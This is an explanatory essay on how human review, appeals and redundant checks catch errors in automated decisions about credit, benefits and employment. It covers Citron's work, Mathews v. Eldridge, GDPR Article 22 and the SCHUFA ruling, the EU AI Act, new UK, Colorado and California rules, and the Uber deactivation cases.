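# Review, appeal and redundancy in automated decisions: how people and AI systems share responsibility for errors

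## What are review, appeal and redundancy, and why do automated decisions need them?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or strongly shapes, using data about that person. Banks use such decisions for credit, governments for benefits, insurers for medical cover and employers for jobs. Software gets some cases wrong, and organisations have three main safeguards. In pre-decision review, a person checks the system's output before the decision takes effect. In an appeal, the affected person asks the organisation, after the decision, to examine it again and possibly change it. Redundancy means having two or more people or systems do the same check, so that one can catch what another misses.

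### One refusal, followed through

Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her $12,000 to replace her car. The bank (the deployer) runs scoring software that it bought from another company (the developer), and the software gives her a credit score of 590. The bank lends at 620 or above. Her credit file includes an unpaid debt that belongs to a stranger with a similar name, and without it she would have scored 660.

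The numbers are invented, but the mix-up is realistic. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early and influential article on automation in US government, describes a federal system for tracing parents who owe child support. The system matched the wrong man to a debt of $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office that it was a mistake.

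A loan officer looks at the bank's refusal before it goes out. This arrangement, in which a person must approve or can change what the system decides, is called a human in the loop. The errors the officer can catch depend on what the screen shows. A score of 590 and the word "decline" give the officer nothing to check. If the screen also lists the debt, with an address where the applicant has never lived, an attentive officer may stop and ask about it. The officer may also let the refusal through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. If the letter goes out with no meaningful human involvement, the decision is solely automated, which triggers the main safeguards in European law.

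Suppose the officer lets it through, and the applicant reads the letter and appeals. She knows the debt isn't hers, which nobody at the bank knew. An appeal can bring new facts like this into a case, which rereading the file can't do. But it also comes late, so she goes without the car in the meantime, and it works well only if the letter mentions the debt. If the letter says only that her score was too low, she won't know what to dispute.

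Suppose the bank has a second officer repeat the assessment. If that officer uses the same credit file and software, they will get the same wrong score of 590. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checkers fail at once because they share a flaw, a data source or a habit. A file from a different credit bureau might well have revealed the stray debt. The value of a second check therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

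Citron found both early and late human checks in American public benefits. Some software for Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, would pay a clinic for ten services when the clinic had billed for twelve, without anyone asking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. The clinic could ask for a review later. In Florida, a worker interviewed people by telephone, decided whether they faced "hardship" that justified cash payments beyond the usual time limit, and entered that decision into the system. The worker was supplying a judgement the software lacked rather than approving a finished answer.

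### Wrongly refusing and wrongly granting

A wrong refusal turns away someone who qualifies under the organisation's own rules, correctly applied to the true facts, and a wrong grant accepts someone who doesn't qualify. The woman with the car suffered a wrong refusal. If the debt on her file had also gone missing from the stranger's file, the bank might have wrongly granted him a loan. He would not have appealed, because hardly anyone complains that a bank lent them money too easily.

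Appeals therefore give a lopsided picture. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are changed wholly or partly in the appellant's favour, so it leaves out wrong grants and refusals that people accepted without appealing.

Lenders can also learn from defaults. A default is only rough evidence that a loan should have been refused, since people who met every rule also lose their jobs. But when a bank refuses an applicant, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. A lender that studies its defaults and ignores its appeals will therefore see mostly loans it should have refused, and will be tempted to refuse more people. Lowering the cut-off to 590 would let this applicant through, but it would also let through others whose debts are real.

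Citron made a similar point about the "No Fly" list, which the US government used to keep suspected terrorists off aircraft. Officials might well study and repair the matching algorithm if a terrorist slipped through, but probably not when it stopped a four-year-old boy. She argued that an organisation that corrects only one type of error builds a bias into the system.

### What software changes

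Her main case was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to determine eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare. Programmers translating policy into code had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. In all, the system made hundreds of thousands of errors, which included both wrongly denying benefits and wrongly granting them. Colorado's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

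A clerk who misremembers an income limit harms the people who come to that desk. The colleague at the next desk probably remembers it correctly, and someone eventually notices that they disagree. Consistency is one of the selling points of automation, but in Colorado it meant that every office had the same wrong limit, which removed the disagreement that might have revealed the mistake.

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, announced that coding errors at the credit-reporting company Equifax had produced inaccurate credit scores for several hundred thousand consumers. Equifax then shared these scores with lenders, and they would have looked ordinary to a loan officer at any one bank. In *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the CFPB traced the problem to "test code" that the company had introduced into a live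 scoring server.

Software is also hard to question. An applicant can ask an official to explain a decision, and a lawyer can press him on it at a hearing. With software, someone has to reconstruct the reasons from records, and Colorado's system kept no audit trail, or log of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Under federal law she counts as homeless and may qualify for more food stamps, but the system classes her as not homeless. The worker may have entered the stay with the sister wrongly, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The error might even come from the worker's answer when the screen asked whether the woman was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. She can't tell which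 of these happened, so she doesn't know whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes two causes of this opacity. Some models are so complex that even experts struggle to follow them, and some companies keep the workings secret. The difference matters because a court order could reveal a trade secret but would not make a complex model any simpler. Complexity and secrecy don't fully explain the Colorado example, because the state also had no log to consult.

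The bank's own staff may not know why an applicant was refused either. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that did not repeal the credit statute behind it. The practical difficulty also remains, because an employee who doesn't know the reason can't explain it or judge whether it was a good one.

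In Colorado, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but the errors still went out. Citron blames automation bias, and concludes that a system with human reviewers may differ little from one without them. The Colorado record supports this only in part, because she also reports that workers entered fictitious data to get round the system's faults, and that officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Those workers evidently knew the system was wrong but had no proper way to change it. That is a different problem from trusting it too much, and training would not have solved it.

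She wanted agencies not only to teach hearing officers about automation bias but also to make them explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's findings. She also called for audit trails, published source code, and tests that run hypothetical cases with known answers through the software before launch and after every policy change. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) later extended the argument to automated scoring, asking that people get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a score that miscategorises them.

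### How much checking is enough?

Every safeguard takes time or money, and US courts have a test for deciding when the government owes people another one. The test comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but his benefits stopped. He sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before they stopped.

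The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra procedure would demand.

The Court ruled that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. It had required a prior hearing for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but disability insurance did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought a wrongful cut-off would usually do less harm. Eligibility depended mostly on medical reports, which people can assess on paper. Eldridge's representative could see the evidence, and Eldridge could respond to it before the benefits stopped. More hearings would also cost money, as would paying ineligible people while they waited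 for one.

The existing procedure already contained all the safeguards in the loan example. A two-person team at the state agency made the finding, and a federal examiner reviewed it before payments ended. Afterwards the claimant could ask the state agency to reconsider, usually with different staff, then go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and eventually to court. The federal review was a weaker check on wrongly ending benefits than it appears because, as the Court mentions in a footnote, the examiner could not revise a finding in the claimant's favour. An examiner who thought the claimant was still disabled could only send the file back, and the state agency could repeat its finding.

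The two sides also disagreed about how often the first decision was wrong. Claimants won 58.6% of the appeals that followed an unsuccessful reconsideration. Measured against all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2%, and it fell to 3.3% when the government left out the cases that reconsideration had already corrected. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first decision had been wrong.

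Due process limits what governments do, so the test does not bind a private bank, but it still works quite well as a way of thinking about the car loan. The applicant's interest is usually moderate, since a few weeks without a car is less serious than a few weeks without food, but it is much greater if she needs the car to get to work. The risk of error depends on how often credit files mix up two people. Among the possible extra safeguards, a formal hearing would add little, because documents can settle whose debt it is. Telling her which debt counted against her and reading her reply would probably provide most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost. The bank's burden is the staff time this takes across all its refusals, plus the losses on any bad loans that a hurried or lenient reviewer approves.

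Citron objects that this weighing goes wrong for software if the court looks at one case at a time. In the older cases, the main cost of a safeguard recurred with every use. A full hearing for nine suspended pupils would have been cheap, but in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) the Supreme Court refused to require one because it was considering the cost of hearings for every future suspension. Hiring an expert to find a fault in software is expensive, but the expense comes only once, and the correction benefits everyone whose case goes through the system.

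Suppose an expert examination of the bank's scoring software costs $40,000, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,000. The examination is not worth paying for in her case alone. But if the same fault would cause 500 wrong refusals a year, removing it saves those applicants $500,000 in the first year. Even with only a one-in-ten chance that the expert finds such a fault, the expected saving is $50,000, which is more than the examination costs.

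The argument is good, but it has limits. Citron treats later use of the corrected software as practically free, but somebody has to correct it first, and Colorado took about two years to remove the unlawful limits for cancer patients, despite newspaper reports about them. The argument also suits hand-written rules better than scores that a model has learned from data, where there may be no single wrong line to delete. It helps the woman with the stranger's debt only if the software regularly confuses people with similar names; if her case is a one-off, she needs someone to look at her file.

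### Three meanings of responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for turning the applicant down, they may be asking who did the task, who must answer for the decision, or who bears the loss or compensates her for it. Software can do the task, as it did here by computing her score. Answering for the decision means giving reasons, facing criticism and changing the result if the reasons fail, and for that she has to turn to the bank or someone who works there. The applicant bears the loss until someone compensates her.

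Organisations can separate these, by accident or on purpose. In the Equifax case, a server calculated the results and lenders received them. Equifax had to answer for them, because the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found that it had failed to maintain reasonable procedures to assure accuracy. It also had to pay a $15 million civil penalty, which covered its poor handling of consumer disputes as well as the coding error. Inside a bank, responsibility can pass down to an officer who has a minute per case and sees only the score, but may still have to answer for the refusal. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". Where no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap".

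Citron argues that compensation afterwards does not make earlier checks unnecessary, because programming mistakes happen all the time, officials know that they happen, and the agency controls the software, so it can check before it takes something away. She contrasts these mistakes with the loss in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), in which a prisoner sued because guards had negligently lost goods that he had ordered by post. The Supreme Court held that a claim for compensation was enough, since the state could not have foreseen the loss and held a hearing beforehand.

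## When does the law entitle a person to human review?

The woman who wanted the car loan needs a statute that gives her a right to a review by a private bank. Whether she has one depends on where she lives and what the loan officer did. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, her rights apply only if the software decided without meaningful human involvement. In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, she will be able to ask for a review even if an officer made the final decision, but the bank won't have to provide one that is commercially unreasonable. In California, she probably has no right to a review under the new privacy rules, although someone applying for a flat might.

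### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's benefits is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

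Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, was a right that people had to invoke or a prohibition. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) argued that the answer had far-reaching consequences in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If people had to invoke the right, a bank could automate every refusal and wait for objections, whereas under a prohibition it needs a legal ground before the software decides its first case. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition. It therefore applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

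The prohibition has three exceptions, which Ireland's regulator lists in the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may leave the decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

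The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, but its automated decision is hard to call "necessary" because loan officers can assess a $12,000 loan, as they did for decades. A lender that promises thousands of applicants an answer within seconds has a better argument for necessity. The bank could instead ask for her consent, but under the GDPR consent counts only if she can refuse without suffering for it, so the bank would have to offer a human assessment to anyone who said no.

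If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must give her at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When she asks, an employee reopens the case and she explains that the debt belongs to a stranger. This is much less than the hearing Eldridge wanted, since a letter may be enough to express a point of view. The GDPR generally gives the bank one month to answer such a request, which it can extend by two more in complicated cases. Article 22 does not specify how senior the employee must be or what evidence they must look at.

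The right to human review is weaker when a statute authorises the automated decision, as it might for welfare benefits or taxes. Article 22 then leaves the safeguards to that statute and does not require them to include human intervention. The Irish regulator therefore says only that the safeguards "may" include it. Someone whose benefits stop has to look up what the national law provides, and often has more at stake than someone applying for a car loan.

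Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Even under one of the exceptions, an organisation can use it for a solely automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would recast the prohibition as a list of permitted cases and let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would remove the bank's difficulty with "necessary" but keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the change, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*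 lists the original article as still in force.

### When a credit score is already a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency, which makes it less obvious who made the decision. A German bank refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, in which case Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA.

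The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which software did alone. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person, which depended on how banks used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend.

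The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would know how it had produced the score but would owe OQ nothing under Article 22. The bank would owe her the safeguards but would know too little about the score to make them useful. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the judgment puts Article 22's duties on the credit agency as well as the lender.

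This helps someone with a stranger's debt on her file. An employee at the agency can remove the debt, which corrects her score for every lender that buys it. But that employee can't grant her the loan, so she may still need to go back to the bank.

It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Article 22 surely covers a bank that follows the score in 98 of 100 cases and surely doesn't cover one that treats it as a minor item in a long interview, but the court set no percentage for the cases in between. The bank in the car loan example also runs the scoring software itself, unlike OQ's bank. The same reasoning would seem to apply if its loan officer nearly always follows the score, since otherwise a bank could avoid Article 22 by bringing the scoring in-house and having an employee approve the results. But the judgment concerned a separate agency, and a court could treat in-house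 scoring differently.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists many of these, including scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and hiring and dismissing workers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

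Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, it must tell those people.

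None of this requires a person to look at every refusal. A bank could arguably comply with a trained supervisor who watches the pattern of results, examines unusual cases and can switch the software off. That supervisor might well spot a fault that affected thousands of applicants, but would probably miss a stranger's debt on a single credit file. The refusals would also still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody would have been meaningfully involved in each one. The applicant therefore needs the GDPR, rather than the oversight rules, to have her own refusal reviewed.

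She also has to wait for the AI Act's protection. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties will not apply to most systems already on the market unless their developers significantly change the design. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

### The UK allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation can now generally make such decisions without meeting one of the three European exceptions, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The tighter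 restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive information.

In return, the organisation must tell people about significant decisions that software has made about them, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards closely resemble the European ones, but in the UK they apply to all such decisions, including those that a statute authorises.

The change may matter less for the car loan than it appears to. A bank in Dublin that relies on the contract exception can automate the refusal and offer a review afterwards, and a bank in Manchester can do the same with less legal justification. The change matters more for an employer that wants software to reject job applicants. The employer would struggle to show that full automation was necessary for a contract, and an applicant who badly needs the job is hardly free to refuse consent. Under the EU rules, that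 employer would probably have to involve a person before sending the rejections, whereas in the UK it can send them first and involve a person only if an applicant complains.

The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could narrow or widen the range of decisions that entitle a person to human review without a new act of Parliament.

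### Colorado's right to reconsideration

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have written their own laws. Colorado's is the broadest of the state laws discussed here in one important respect, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, ties the right to human review to software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law covers decisions in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a person are exempt.

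Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of an employer with several hundred applications for one job. Software ranks the applicants, and the hiring manager mainly interviews those near the top. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome for all the applicants ranked lower.

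A company in Europe can avoid Article 22 by having a person, rather than the software, make the real decision, which gives it an incentive to do so. Colorado's law lacks that incentive. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that there is no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, so an employer who pays for careful review beforehand must still offer reconsideration afterwards. But a company also gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, and the affected person can ask for reconsideration without a dispute over how much the reviewer did. This seems a reasonable trade, given how easily the loan officer in the example let a wrong refusal through.

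After an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision.

The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The bank would therefore have to let the applicant correct the record of the stranger's debt, but she could not directly correct the score of 590. She also needs the reconsideration, so that someone decides her case again without the debt.

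The bank has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that help define the phrase. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

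These factors resemble the *Mathews* test, but the ones National Law Review names don't include the risk of error or the value of the extra check. A company could in principle argue that review costs too much without estimating how many mistakes it would find.

The argument that human review costs too much looks weak for a large lender. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applications a year, 3% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. That is 600 reviews and 450 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. A small business that rents its screening software and has nobody trained to question its results could make a more convincing case.

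The act also has large exemptions. Its main duties do not apply to most health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers, and insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most surprisingly, the act lists public benefits among its covered areas, but the Department of Law wrote in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that reading, Colorado's own law would not cover the benefits system that Citron described.

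Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still bring discrimination claims under older laws. The act includes a rule for dividing fault between developer and deployer in those claims.

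Enforcement may not begin in January. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law that this act has replaced. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge then blocked enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Companies also cannot be penalized for violations during that period. The order came before the new act, but Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the underlying motion, which the attorney general joined, also referred to "any legislation replacing or amending" the old law.

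Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) treats the restriction as applying to the new act. It adds that xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to seek an injunction, but may decide not to. The act still takes effect on 1 January, so people will be entitled to a review from then, but at first no one will be able to penalise companies that refuse one.

### California and Connecticut

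California's new rules under its consumer privacy act also begin on 1 January 2027, but their test for when they apply is closer to the European one. The software must "substantially replace" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It doesn't meet that test if a person understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes non-profit organisations.

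A California company that uses software for significant decisions can therefore involve a qualified person from the start, in which case these rules don't apply. Otherwise, it must either let people opt out and offer them another process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

Most companies will probably prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out, because it costs less. Suppose a landlord's software assesses 1,000 applicants and refuses 300. If a tenth of all applicants opt out, someone must assess 100 cases by hand, including many that the software would have approved. If a tenth of the 300 refused applicants appeal, there are only 30 cases to review. An appeal also directs human attention to people who have a reason to complain. But by the time an applicant wins, the landlord may have let the flat to someone else, which an opt-out could have prevented.

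California's rules have gaps that Colorado's act doesn't. A business need not offer either option when it uses software solely to assess a job applicant's ability to do the work, if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant who suspects that the software doesn't work can't use an appeal to find out. The rules also cover only whether someone gets a service, so they would not cover an applicant who gets the car loan at a very high interest rate, whereas Colorado's act also covers terms bad enough to amount to a refusal. California's privacy act also exempts personal information that the federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. The woman with the car would therefore probably have no claim under these rules, even though they list lending as a covered decision.

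A separate California bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer that relied primarily on one would need human corroboration and would have to notify the worker, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. For example, if software flagged a warehouse worker as too slow, the manager would have to look for other evidence, such as whether a conveyor belt had broken down that week, before disciplining the worker.

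California's legislature sent SB 947 to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of its 2026 session. He had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. SB 947 was awaiting his signature when CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) appeared on 3 September. If he signs it, its duties would begin on 1 July 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) analyses the version that the Senate considered in May, which gave enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors and also allowed civil lawsuits.

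The first requirement to take effect under Connecticut's 2026 act is disclosure. Since 1 October, the state's employers have had to say in their formal notices before large layoffs whether the layoffs involved AI, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. This may give workers a reason to ask questions, but it does not itself entitle them to have a person review the decision to lay them off.

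### Who has to act first

| Law and start date | Trigger | Timing of review | Who may decide | Remedy | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (2018) | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Usually afterwards, on request | A person acting for the organisation | Human intervention, a chance to comment and contest; compensation for harm | Data protection authorities and courts |
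| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (2 December 2027 for Annex III) | High-risk use of an AI system | During use, without a request | Trained staff with authority to override | No individual right to review under these articles | National market regulators |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (February 2026) | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Afterwards, on request | A person acting for the organisation | Information, human intervention, a chance to comment and contest | Data protection regulator and courts |
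| Colorado SB 26-189 (1 January 2027) | Output that materially influences an adverse decision | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Trained reviewer with authority to override | Correction of data and reconsideration | Attorney general only |
| California privacy rules (1 January 2027) | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making | Opt-out beforehand or appeal afterwards | On appeal, a person who can overturn the result | Another process or a new decision | State privacy agency and attorney general |
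| California SB 947 (1 July 2027, if signed) | Sole or primary reliance on software to discipline or dismiss | Before the employer acts | A person who corroborates the output | Notice, access to data and civil remedies | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors and courts |

The GDPR's prohibition, the AI Act and SB 947 require the organisation to act before anyone complains, by finding a legal ground, training its staff or looking for other evidence. This protects people who would never have appealed, including those who don't know that software was involved.

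Rights to a review after the decision put much more of the burden on the person. The woman refused a car loan in Dublin, Manchester or Denver has to read the letter, realise that something is wrong and ask for a review, often soon enough for the answer to be of any use. If she assumes that her score was correct, she gets no review. Each of these laws reduces the burden by requiring the organisation to tell her about the automated decision, and Colorado also requires a company to justify refusing a review.

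If the bank ignores her, her options also depend on where she is. In Dublin or Manchester she can complain to a regulator or go to court herself. In Denver she can complain to the attorney general. The attorney general would first have to be free to enforce the act, and would then usually give the bank 60 days to fix the problem.

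## What makes a human review more than a formality?

In Europe, the woman who was refused the car loan can demand a review only if the loan officer who glanced at her score was not meaningfully involved in the decision. Drivers who lost their Uber accounts brought an instructive court case on this point, and a separate complaint about the ride-hailing company has since led to a large fine.

### Two employees in Kraków

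Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. They went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its fraud-detection software, which applied dozens of rules, only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then decided. Under company protocols, these employees were to consider facts beyond the software's output. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case.

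The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021 and held that the decisions were not solely automated. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) trace the result to a rule of Dutch civil procedure that a court treats one side's statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team, so the court never examined whether the employees did what the protocols required.

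The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine it, and in April 2023 it ruled for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the employees worked in Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court also found no examples or figures showing that the team talked to temporarily blocked drivers before deciding whether to remove them for good, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

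The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. In an interview, a driver can explain that a road was closed or that a passenger asked for a detour, and the software may have no data on either. An interview doesn't prove that the human review was real, since the interviewer may have already decided, but it is much better evidence than a protocol.

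The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków employees did more than approve everything without looking. It did not find that they had actually worked this way, and Uber still maintained that the review was meaningful. An organisation whose staff review cases carefully but write nothing down could lose in the same way.

The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the three drivers, and rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanations. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

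### A fine for having no reviewer

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824.99 million. Only one GDPR fine has been larger. The case covered conduct between 2018 and 2022 and began with a complaint on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The French regulator passed the complaint to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

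According to the AP, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as by taking long routes to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

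Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. However, DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports Uber saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by software alone, which, unlike "never", would come close to admitting that it once did.

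The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for losing an account, and it excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the AP has not published a total, so outsiders can't tell how many people the practice affected. In its reported reply, Uber also doesn't deny that software imposed the temporary suspensions, so it will still have to defend them even if it wins the argument about permanent removals.

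Letting software suspend an account before a person reviews it can make sense. If a driver is cheating passengers, waiting a day for a reviewer means another day of inflated fares. But an honest driver who is suspended loses income until a person looks at the case.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported on 4 November that Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final. The company is also still contesting the AP's fines of €10 million from 2023 and €290 million from 2024.

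The fine reveals little about how thorough a review must be, because the AP found no review to assess. The 2023 judgment and the draft guidance that the AP published in March 2025 are more useful for that. PPC Land reports that under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when the case calls for it.

### Involvement before, intervention after

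The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes two kinds of human review in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). "Human involvement" is what people do while the organisation is making the decision, and it determines whether the special safeguards for automated decisions apply. "Human intervention" comes after a solely automated decision, when the affected person asks someone to look at it again.

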